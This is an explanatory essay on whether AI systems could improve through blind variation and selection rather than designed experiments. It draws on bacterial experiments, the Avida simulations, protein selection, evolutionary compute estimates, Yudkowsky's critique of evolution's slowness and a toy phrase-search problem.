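# Could AI capability gains come from blind variation and selection rather than designed experiments?

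## What counts as blind variation, selection and a designed experiment

Blind variation and selection is a way of improving something without understanding it. A process makes many changes with no indication of which will help, then tests the results and keeps the best ones. Biological evolution is the familiar example. Engineers and scientists often design experiments instead to learn why something works, then use what they learn to build the next version. People can use either method to make AI more capable, and so can AI systems that help with that work. Researchers disagree about how much selection could improve AI without designed experiments, especially if no test involved the physical world. Some of that disagreement is about facts, and a fair amount comes from people using the same terms differently.

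### What can vary in an AI system

Most current AI systems rest on a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one fragment at a time, and one that predicts well can also write text, including computer programs. Training sets the weights. In ordinary training, a computer calculates which small adjustment to each weight would reduce the error on the current examples, so the adjustments are far from blind. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a problem, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

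Besides the weights, developers can change the code that defines and runs the network, and the training recipe, which includes the data, the order in which they are used and the settings of the training algorithm. They can also change the program around the model, which controls what text the model receives, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. Testing a change to this program may take minutes, while testing a new training recipe requires training a model with it.

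### What "blind" means

The phrase "blind variation and selective retention" comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell. In a 1960 article he argued that creative thought, like other processes that produce knowledge, works by producing trial ideas and keeping the few that pass a check. Simonton (2022) recounts in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell gave examples and a few suggested criteria for "blind" instead of a precise definition, and never required the variations to be random. Years later Campbell tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", but the new term did not catch on.

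The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner has done the most useful tidying. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three things people mean by the word:

- Random variation: every possible change is equally likely.
- Undirected variation: the chance that a change occurs does not depend on whether it would help.
- Unjustified variation: whoever produces the change does not know in advance whether it is any good.

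Biologists use "blind" in the undirected sense, which is also the more useful sense for AI. In the "unjustified" sense, nearly all research is blind, since researchers seldom know beforehand that an idea will work, and the answer to whether blind search can improve AI would trivially be yes.

Kronfeldner borrows a formal definition of directed mutation from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose a gene has two forms, A and a. Let *u* be the chance that A mutates into a, *v* the chance that a mutates into A, and *w* the fitness of each form. Mutation is directed if *u* > *v* and this is because *w*(a) > *w*(A). A helpful change can therefore be the most likely one and still be blind, as long as its helpfulness is not what makes it likely.

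Undirected variation can still be biased, as it is in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Any letter of DNA can change into three others, and one of those changes, called a transition, is to a chemically similar letter. Without bias, transitions would make up about 33% of single-letter mutations. In *E. coli* they make up about 54%, according to *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025). This bias affects which beneficial mutations are available for selection, but it does not respond to what the bacterium needs.

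Blindness also comes in degrees. Kronfeldner describes a scale of "coupling" between the causes that produce variations and the causes that select them. At zero coupling, variation is wholly undirected, and at 100% every variation is already the right one, so no selection is needed. Most human problem-solving falls somewhere between. Simonton rates a related quantity, the creator's prior knowledge of whether an idea will work, from 0 for ignorance to 1 for full expertise. When James Watson was working out how the four DNA bases pair up inside the double helix, he had four combinations to try and knew that one of them must fit, so each try scores about a quarter. The two scales can differ because Simonton's measures what somebody knows while Kronfeldner's measures what causes the variation, but both allow many degrees between pure chance and foresight.

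A bias left behind by earlier selection is harder to classify. Kronfeldner distinguishes it from coupling, which would have to come from current selection. *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, a 2022 survey of new mutations in a small flowering plant, reported that mutations were two-thirds rarer in essential genes and presented this as a challenge to the idea that mutation has no direction. A later analysis, *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*, disputes the link with importance but accepts that mutation rates differ between genes. Even if the plant result holds, it looks like an effect of past selection. It would mean that essential genes mutate less often, not that a plant gets a particular mutation because it currently needs it. The same distinction will matter for language models, which carry habits from old human writing and can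 also read the latest scores.

### The fluctuation test

An experiment can test whether variation is blind in a given case. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the liquid clears within hours as the cells die. Often it later turns cloudy again, because a few cells survived and produced resistant descendants. Luria and Delbrück (1943) considered two explanations in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*. Some cells might have mutated before the virus arrived, and the virus merely killed the others, or contact with the virus might have given every cell a small chance of surviving and passing on immunity. Retesting the survivors' offspring could not show which explanation was right, because the offspring would be resistant under both.

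Their solution was to look at the spread of the results from many separate cultures. They started each culture from a small number of *E. coli*, between 50 and 500 cells, let it grow to its limit, spread some or all of it on a plate covered with virus, and counted the resistant colonies. If the virus induces resistance, every cell has the same small chance at the same late moment. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If mutations happen during growth, the count depends heavily on when they happen. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, give the arithmetic for a culture that doubles ten times: a mutation at the start can leave 1,024 resistant cells, and one after the eighth doubling leaves four. Most cultures should therefore show few survivors or none, and now and then one should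 hit a jackpot. Luria and Delbrück derived the likely size of the effect:

variance / mean ≈ *NCa* / ln(*NCa*)

*N* is the number of bacteria in a culture, *C* is the number of cultures and *a* is the mutation rate, so *NCa* is roughly the total number of mutations across all the cultures. When that total is large, the ratio is far above 1.

Luria and Delbrück first checked that the plating method was not itself causing the variation. In each of three tests, they took ten samples from a single culture. The mean numbers of resistant colonies were 16.7, 51.4 and 3.3, and the variances were 15, 27 and 3.8, about what sampling error would produce. By contrast, an experiment with 20 separate cultures gave a mean of 11.35 and a variance of 694. Eleven of the 20 samples had no resistant colonies, and one had 107. The standard deviation in that experiment was 2.3 times the mean, compared with the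 0.94 times their theory predicted.

Luria and Delbrück took this as proof that resistance arose independently of the virus "in our case". They were right to limit the claim, because perhaps half of all bacteria carry CRISPR-Cas, an immune system through which they can acquire resistance by storing pieces of DNA from viruses they encounter. Greenspan and Kukan point out that the strain in the 1943 experiments had no working version, presumably by luck.

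The original data also leave room for a little directed variation. In *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017) fitted three models to the old counts: earlier mutation only, virus-induced resistance only, and a mixture. For the experiment with 100 cultures, the purely virus-induced model failed by an enormous margin, but earlier mutation alone was only two to three times as probable as the mixture. For another experiment, with 87 cultures, none of the models fitted because the jackpots were too big. So the fluctuation test can reject a wholly directed process, but it is much weaker at showing that a process is wholly blind.

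### The generate-and-filter loop

Variation by itself improves nothing until something filters it. Put the two together and the result is a loop simple enough for a computer to run unattended:

1. Propose some candidates, such as programs, sets of weights or training recipes.
2. Score each one.
3. Keep the best scorers and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors.
5. Vary the copies.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the varied copies.

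In the bacterial cultures, cell division makes the copies, mutation varies them, and infection by the virus both tests the cells and kills those that fail. Software usually divides these jobs among separate components. A proposer, which can be anything from a random-number generator to a language model, generates candidates. An evaluator scores them, and its scores determine which survive. Each round starts from the survivors of the last, so small gains can accumulate. That is why people call the process cumulative selection, and why it can be much faster than guessing afresh every time.

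The loop has had several names. *The trial-and-error method*, an essay on evolutionary systems, treats Campbell's phrase, Karl Popper's "trial and error-elimination" and the "generate and test" of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as labels for one mechanism. It drops the word "blind" because human choices are often informed. That seems right about the loop, since steps 1 and 5 can be blind or informed to any degree without changing the other steps.

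A candidate survives the loop because it scored well, and no step requires anyone to know why it did. Simonton illustrates a possible drawback with a chemist who finds that a common catalyst works for a new reaction but has no sound idea why it should. The discovery is real, but it may be a fluke that holds only under unreliable conditions, and the chemist cannot tell whether it is without further work.

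### Tests that rank and tests that explain

A designed experiment is meant to do further work of that kind. But the word "experiment" alone doesn't separate designed experiments from selection. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, open with a dictionary entry that covers both examining a hypothesis and finding out whether something untried works. (The third author is the same Donald Campbell, known among psychologists mostly for his work on experimental method.) Step 2 of the loop does the second of these, so selection involves many tests, and it makes little sense to contrast it with testing as such.

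People choose ranking tests and explaining tests for different reasons. A ranking test evaluates a candidate that might be worth keeping. Researchers run an explaining test where rival explanations predict different results, and the result bears on many candidates that nobody has tried. The thing they test in an explaining test may be of no use to anyone. Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single culture to rule out a mundane explanation for the scatter. Those samples could not have shown where resistance came from, and Luria and Delbrück were not trying to breed resistant bacteria.

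*Experimental Design*, an encyclopedia article, credits the modern form of designed experiments mainly to R. A. Fisher, who developed it between 1919 and 1930 while planning field trials at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. Fisher required that an experiment supply its own estimate of how much results vary for reasons other than the treatments. He assigned treatments at random and grouped plots to balance out known differences between them. Tests used to rank candidates benefit from the same precautions, because luck can make a worse candidate score higher.

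Suppose an AI developer makes ten changes to a training recipe and the resulting model scores higher. Under selection, the higher score is enough reason to keep the new recipe. To learn which changes mattered, the developer could run an experiment called an ablation, training ten more models, each without one of the changes. The developer expects most of these models to be worse and doesn't plan to use any of them. The boundary between selection and designed experiments is not perfectly sharp, because a long record of the scores used to rank models also contains information about what works, if someone analyses it.

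People often confuse the question of whether the proposals are blind with another question, whether scoring them requires the physical world. Simonton allows for both kinds of scoring in human thought, where a person can check an idea against the world or against a mental picture of it. A computer can likewise score a candidate without a laboratory. There are ordinary examples of both blind and non-blind proposals being scored each way.

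| | Scoring inside a computer | Scoring by a physical test |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind proposals** | Random edits to a program's code, with each version run on a set of test cases | Random mutations in bacteria, with a virus killing the sensitive cells |
| **Informed proposals** | A language model rewrites a program after reading earlier scores, and the computer times the new version | A chemist picks a molecule because its shape should fit a protein, then measures the binding in an assay |

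A physical test here means one that depends on something outside the computer, such as a protein or a robot's leg. Timing a program doesn't count, even though the result depends on the chip. Ablations don't count either, since the developer with ten spare models can train and score all of them inside the data centre. An AI laboratory could therefore give up physical tests altogether and still spend most of its computing budget on designed experiments.

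## The view that selection without foresight is enough

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer or planned experiments. Some computer scientists conclude that a similar search, run on computers, could produce AI as capable as people even if nobody understood how the result worked. Many programmers share the attitude behind this conclusion. Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, warned against thinking that anyone could design something better than what comes from "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error with a feedback cycle" (posted by Willison, 2007). Torvalds was talking about software development, and people who send in changes to Linux have some foresight about what those changes will do, so evolution is a much purer example of blind variation and selection.

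### Evolution as an existence proof

The computer scientist Jeff Clune makes the fullest argument of this kind for AI in *AI-GAs* (2019). He describes the usual approach as manual, with researchers inventing components of intelligence one at a time and assuming that somebody will eventually combine them. He lists dozens of components and expects them to be hard to combine, because one that works well with some of the others may not work with the rest. He instead proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would search automatically for a neural network's layout, learning rule, and training tasks. Clune calls learning as much as possible automatically "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already done it once.

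Clune also appeals to the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand, then wrote parts and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 let the algorithm learn everything, which worked best. That history is better evidence for automation than for blind variation, since these systems learn through calculated adjustments to their weights. Clune's proposal doesn't depend on blind variation either, because he treats evolution and reinforcement learning as two options for the outer search.

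Choosing what to select for is hard. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who research evolutionary search, about trying to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by keeping those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so selection cannot favor any of them. A misleading score is worse, because it rewards small improvements that lead to a dead end. Rewarding engineers for slightly faster ways of heating food would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

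Stanley and Lehman's answer is open-ended search, which has no fixed destination and keeps producing new things, any of which may turn out to be a stepping stone. Clune wants algorithms that invent new tasks as the systems trained on them improve. He cites an early example by Jonathan Brant and Stanley, in which a program kept adding new mazes to a collection, each solvable by at least one artificial agent. He argues that without new tasks, progress stays within the original one. Programs have become very strong at Go by playing against themselves, but playing more Go will not teach them to drive. Natural evolution had no target either, so open-ended search is arguably closer to the biological precedent than a loop with one fixed score. Someone, or some program, must still decide which new tasks are worth keeping.

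### Twelve populations of bacteria

Experiments can test whether mutation and selection keep finding improvements, even though nobody can rerun the evolution of the human brain. The best-known one began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same clone. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the routine. Each population lives in 10 millilitres of broth containing a little glucose. Every day a researcher moves 1% of it to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold, originally to about 500 million cells. That takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 doublings, or generations, a day. The bacteria cannot exchange genes, so new mutations are the only source of variation. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive.

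*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* explains that researchers measure fitness by mixing evolved bacteria with the ancestor in equal proportions and seeing which grows more over one daily cycle. All the populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, according to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, although biologists twenty years earlier might have predicted that fitness would peak within a few thousand. The gains have slowed a lot, but Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, reports that a curve on which gains keep shrinking but never stop fits the data better than one with a ceiling, and also predicted later measurements.

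*The stagnation paradox* points out that fitness in these results means success in competition, not simply faster growth. When the evolved bacteria grow by themselves, they produce fewer cells than the ancestor does, though larger ones. Selection has made them better at beating their rivals under one daily routine, which need not make them better at anything else. Selection has also been wasteful. Lenski has estimated that each population went through hundreds of millions of mutations in its first 20,000 generations, and that only 10 to 20 beneficial ones spread to every cell.

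Most of the gains came from better use of glucose. The broth also contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, left over from an old recipe. *E. coli* normally can't take up citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, roughly 15 years, some cells in one of the twelve populations began to use it weakly. A DNA duplication had placed a copy of an inactive citrate transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. By 33,000 generations, further mutations had made their descendants so much better at using citrate that the population grew several times larger.

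Blount considered two explanations for the long wait. The change might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have made it more likely. To test these, Blount revived cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells became citrate users, and neither did any of 9 trillion cells from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced citrate users significantly more often, though still very rarely. So earlier mutations had made the change more likely, but selection cannot have favoured them for that reason, because the benefit was still thousands of generations away.

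Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, then tested the key mutation by inserting a switched-on transporter gene into the ancestor and into 23 clones from before citrate use appeared. It gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1%, near the limit of what such tests can detect. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 clones, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. Leon and colleagues conclude that early citrate users would have lost to rivals with better mutations for using glucose. Some of the mutations that won then made citrate use harmful for a long time, so selection for the best immediate gains had blocked the route to a much larger one.

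Biologists disagree about how much the 15 years show. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no further citrate users have arisen in Lenski's experiment. Yet their group had obtained 46 citrate-using mutants in 12 to 100 generations by leaving bacteria with citrate for much longer after the other food ran out. Lenski replies that his group's replays also produced some citrate users within weeks, and that citrate use in his experiment still depended on earlier mutations. Both sides may be right. Nobody directed the mutations in either experiment, but Minnich and Hovde's group greatly shortened the wait by choosing a different schedule of selection.

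### Programs that reproduce in a computer

Lenski has also studied evolution inside a computer, where researchers can trace every ancestor and run all tests in software. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported experiments with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate at random and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Each time a program copied itself, each instruction had a 0.0025 chance of changing into one of the 25 other possible instructions. Mutations could also add or delete instructions.

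A program that computed certain logical functions earned extra processing time and so reproduced faster. There were nine such functions, and harder ones earned more. The easiest doubled a program's speed, while the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The shortest program for it that the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions. They ran populations under different rewards and counted how many evolved EQU:

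| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more variants, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. Neither group could explore more than a tiny fraction of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the original length. Rewarding simpler functions allowed EQU to evolve because programs that computed it reused code that had evolved for those functions, although no particular simpler function was essential.

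In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into a program that computed EQU, but the actual lines of descent took between 51 and 721 steps. In one population, the mutation immediately before EQU appeared had cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation at that point. A search that immediately discards every candidate worse than its parent would have missed those routes.

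Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they biased the experiment toward success by rewarding the intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler useful ones. That is a fair reply about biology, but it leaves open where such a series of useful steps would come from in AI. In Avida, people who already knew which functions were simple and which were hard wrote the list of rewards, so the scoring involved some foresight even though the mutations did not.

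### Proteins from random sequences

Biochemists use selection to make new proteins without first working out what shape they need, a method called directed evolution. It often starts from a natural protein, but the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak started from random ones. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library (2001)*, they looked for proteins that bind to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains of 80. Keefe and Szostak made 6 trillion such chains. One round of this kind of selection goes as follows:

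1. Make a large collection of random genes and copy each into messenger RNA, the molecule from which cells read the instructions for a protein.
2. Turn each RNA into a protein in a test tube, using a chemical link that keeps the protein attached to its own RNA.
3. Expose the mixture to ATP fixed to a solid material and wash away whatever fails to stick.
4. Release the proteins that stuck and copy their RNA back into DNA.
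5. Multiply that DNA for the next round, with deliberate copying errors if the survivors are to vary.

The link in step 2 lets the experimenters recover the instructions for a successful protein without knowing its structure. Keefe and Szostak found four apparently unrelated proteins that bind ATP. Brem (2001) notes in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* that no known organism contains them. Four out of 6 trillion is a minimum, since the procedure loses some proteins that would have worked. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ binds ATP comparably well.

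Chance alone can therefore supply a working starting point, at least for a task as simple as sticking to another molecule. But one in 100 billion is only good odds when trillions of candidates can be tried at once in a test tube. Nobody could train 100 billion large language models to find one that works. Critics of blind search rely on mathematical limits on the speed of selection, which make the problem more general.

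### How much computation evolution would take

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) separates two arguments from evolution. The first is that intelligence cannot be extremely hard to produce if a blind process produced it, so human engineers will probably manage it too. This argument has little bearing on selection as a method, and it needs some independent reason to be optimistic about engineers. The second is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution by running evolutionary algorithms. Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how fast the computers would need to be.

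They left out most of life's history, on the grounds that an AI developer doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell, and counted only nervous systems. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they multiplied this by ten to cover other animals. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running everything a billion times faster than life:

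10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × operations per second for each neuron

The last number depends on how much detail the simulation needs, and could be as high as 10¹⁰. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year, though the figures they list for the simplest neuron models give a low end of about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. They concluded that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

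A deliberate search could need far less computation than evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in contests between parasites and immune systems, and it often worked against intelligence because brains use a lot of energy. Engineers could also skip kinds of mutation that are nearly always fatal. Shulman and Bostrom say a deliberate search might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. They doubt that a large enough reduction is possible.

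Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom think simple artificial environments would probably work better than realistic ones, since people can design them to reward reasoning. If the simulated world had to be physically realistic, as a sceptic might insist, it would need an enormous amount of computation. Robots in the real world would be a poor substitute because they can't run faster than real time, so repeating important stretches of evolution might take them millions of years. If this approach ever works, most of the selection will probably have to happen without physical tests.

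### Whether evolution was lucky

All of this assumes that evolution on Earth didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, intelligent beings will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, because there is nobody to observe the planets where it failed. This observation-selection effect means that our existence may be very weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. If success took extraordinary luck, a computer search might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets, and 10⁴⁴ operations per second would be far too few.

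Their reply depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. Before you know your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because those rooms hold everyone if the coin landed heads but only 1% of people if it landed tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes the two equally likely.

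The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since that would produce many more observers like us. It favours this view so strongly that almost no evidence from biology could count against it, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find this objectionable. On the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved does not support the argument, which needs evidence that a selection effect would not produce anyway.

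Other animals provide one such kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses and crows have since evolved memory and tool use separately from our ancestors. Humans could have existed even if no other lineage had evolved these abilities, so the fact that others did suggests that the abilities are not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. Nervous systems themselves could still have arisen by luck, and so could whatever separates a person from a crow.

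The timing of human evolution also gives some evidence about how much luck it needed. A step in evolution is hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence needs *n* hard steps in a row, and all of them happen within that period, the chance that they are finished within the first fraction *x* of it is *xⁿ*. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, and with hundreds it would be almost zero. This is consistent with a few very lucky steps but not with luck throughout. It also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

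The physicist Brandon Carter drew a less encouraging conclusion from the same timing. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared much earlier, and it would be a coincidence if the usual time matched the lifetime of a planet. He concluded that intelligence probably takes far more time to evolve than most planets have. Shulman and Bostrom call the evidence under the self-sampling assumption mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the argument from evolution. That seems about right. The evidence makes extreme luck less likely, especially for the later steps, but it does not show how much selection would be needed to succeed.

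### Variation shaped by earlier selection

Evolution may also have become better at producing useful variation. The computer scientist Richard Watson argues in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* that evolution "may have started off blind" but has improved with experience. His example is the length of an animal's limbs. If each limb varies separately, becoming taller takes several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off. If the limbs vary together, one mutation can make the whole animal taller. Mutations can also change whether the limbs vary together, so past selection affects what later mutations can do.

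Watson compares this to learning in a neural network. Natural selection changes the connections through which genes switch each other on and off in ways that increase fitness, much as training adjusts a network's weights in ways that increase reward. Watson's group found in computer models that gene networks can learn in the same way as neural networks, and neither requires foresight. Training on old problems can improve a neural network's performance on a new one if the problems have something in common, and evolved connections between genes can help in new conditions for the same reason. Because these results come from models, they are stronger evidence that this can happen than of how much it contributed to the evolution of any real animal.

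In Watson's argument, variation is still blind in the biologists' sense, because past selection biases it without making it respond to current need. But the argument also implies that evolution did not succeed by testing unstructured random changes, which makes it a weaker precedent for computer searches that do only that. By the time human brains evolved, billions of years of selection had shaped the effects that a random mutation could have. Random edits to a computer program have no such history, unless the search can also change how its programs vary or starts with a proposer that has already learned from something else.

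## The view that blind search is too slow without understanding

Others besides Clune have called evolution the only approach certain to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this argument in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, along with proposals to fill a computer with common-sense facts or to copy a brain part by part. Each of these would let people build a mind without knowing how minds work. Yudkowsky agrees that natural selection produced the human brain, but he objects that selection is extremely inefficient and that people who understand what they are building should do much better.

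### Why Yudkowsky calls evolution slow

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay from 2007, Yudkowsky starts with two formulas from population genetics. Suppose a new mutation gives its bearers 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else, in a population of *N*:

chance that the mutation spreads to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations it then takes to spread ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large, has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population. The other 94% of the time it dies out by chance and has to occur again before it can spread. When it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000.

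Adaptations with several interdependent parts take longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%, so A has to become common before B is likely to spread. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes this as a limit on serial depth. Selection can favour many unrelated mutations at once, but parts that depend on each other have to arrive in sequence. A programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon because she can write one part in anticipation of another. She can also learn from a single failed test, and other programmers can copy her solution, whereas a better venom that evolves in snakes doesn't spread to foxes.

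Yudkowsky's favourite example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution is known to have produced about three times, including in ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes ATP. Wheels are efficient, but few of the intermediate forms are useful, so small improvements almost never lead to one.

Not all of this applies to AI. The two formulas describe how a gene spreads by reproduction, but software doesn't have to spread that way. A search program can copy its best candidate to every machine at once, and it can retest a promising candidate so that bad luck doesn't eliminate it. It can also copy useful code from one project into another. It can do all of this even if the variation is blind. The difficulty with interdependent parts also applies to AI, although the Avida experiments showed how much rewarding simpler functions can reduce it.

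Yudkowsky allows that blind search can work. He sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement to our ancestors' brains took much longer than the last, so even an inefficient process kept producing large gains. He also lists a "soup of self-modifying systems", selected by a score, among the ways that runaway self-improvement might begin. His main claim is that, although natural selection has a head start of hundreds of millions of years, the next improvement at any given point should be easier for engineers than for natural selection. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether engineers would be twice as fast or a million times as fast.

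### A challenge about the evidence

A LessWrong post, *[Links] The structure of exploration and exploitation*, asked for evidence that goal-directed experimentation is enormously better than evolutionary discovery once we count the resources it uses. Its author granted that intelligence can think ahead, run experiments, copy other people's solutions and cross gaps where every small change makes things worse, but suspected that the biggest advances come from things nobody knew to look for, and that finding those takes luck with either method.

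One commenter replied that some algorithms are much faster than hill-climbing (keeping any small change that raises the score), even without any knowledge of the problem. That is true of many problems, but only because they have some regularity to exploit. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no search method beats any other when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. Another commenter pointed to the speed of cultural change, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines are evolving about 10 million times faster than living things did. But inventors also use a lot of trial and error, so the speed of technological change can't show how much of the gain comes from planned experiments.

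A longer version of the challenge, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, adds that aircraft still can't match the efficiency and agility of birds and insects. Commenters objected that the comparison is unfair to engineers, because large objects are weaker for their weight than small ones whatever their design. One of them added that circuit layout and memory management, whether done by blind search or by design, involve mathematical problems with no known fast general solution. If none exists, intelligent designers may soon face diminishing returns too, although the cases that come up in practice may be easier than the worst ones.

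The same essay also appeared as *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, and replies to that version questioned the role of luck. One commenter argued that much innovation is engineering, in which people analyse known physical laws, and that luck could not explain how quickly technology has advanced. Another argued instead that since evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, further progress could come the same way, but faster. Nobody in these discussions compared the two methods on the same problem with the same budget.

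### Guessing a hidden phrase

A toy problem similar to one the biologist Richard Dawkins made famous in the 1980s allows that comparison. A searcher tries to find a hidden phrase of 28 characters, each of which is one of 26 letters or a space, and receives a score for every string submitted. There are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰, so a searcher who guesses a whole new string each time needs about that many guesses on average.

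Now let the score be the number of characters in the right place, and start with a string in which every character is wrong. A blind search picks a position at random, changes it to one of the 26 other symbols at random, and keeps the change only if the score rises. When *k* characters are still wrong, the chance of picking one of them is *k*/28, and the chance of then choosing the right symbol is 1/26. The next gain therefore takes 26 × 28 / *k* tries on average. Adding these up for every *k* from 28 down to 1 gives the total:

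26 × 28 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/28) ≈ 2,860 tries

The first gain takes 26 tries on average and the last takes 728, because by then nearly every change replaces a character that was already right.

A methodical searcher can instead work from left to right, trying each symbol in turn until the score rises. With 26 possibilities for each position, finding the right one takes 13.5 tries on average, so the whole phrase takes 28 × 13.5, or about 380 tries.

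Both searches depend on credit for partial success. If a string scores 1 when the whole phrase is right and 0 otherwise, neither search has partial progress to build on. Never repeating a guess would only halve the average number of guesses needed.

| Method | Score counts correct characters | Only the whole phrase scores |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a new string each time | about 10⁴⁰ tries | about 10⁴⁰ tries |
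| Change one random character, keep gains | about 2,860 | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Test characters in order | about 380 | about 10⁴⁰ |

Working methodically makes the search about 7.5 times faster, while a score that gives partial credit makes the blind search more than 10³⁶ times faster. So whether the score gives partial credit can matter far more than whether the search is blind. The advantage of working methodically also grows slowly with the length of the phrase in this problem. For a phrase of a million characters, the methodical searcher would be about 28 times faster.

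An experimenter could do better than either searcher by submitting strings that are almost certainly wrong. A string of 28 E's, for example, would score one point for each E in the phrase. This is an explaining test, since its result rules out strings that nobody has tried.

The puzzle is very easy for blind search, though, because each character adds to the score separately, no change has to wait for another, and the scorer already knows the answer. AI developers don't know the answer in advance, and a program with 27 of its 28 necessary parts may crash just like a program with none. They can sometimes give partial credit, for instance by counting the tests a program passes or timing how long it takes to run. Such scores can be misleading, but without something like them a blind search would have to find all the necessary parts at once, as in the right-hand column.

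### How much one selection can reveal

Information theory limits how much information any search can gain from selection. One bit can rule out half of a set of equally likely possibilities, so finding one string among 27²⁸ takes 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits. Picking the best of *n* candidates has only *n* possible outcomes, so it provides at most log₂ *n* bits, which is 1 bit for two candidates, about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million.

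Each extra bit gained in a single round doubles the number of candidates needed, so one huge round is a poor substitute for many small ones. Getting 133 bits from one round would take about 10⁴⁰ candidates, but 14 rounds of a thousand candidates each could in principle provide as many bits.

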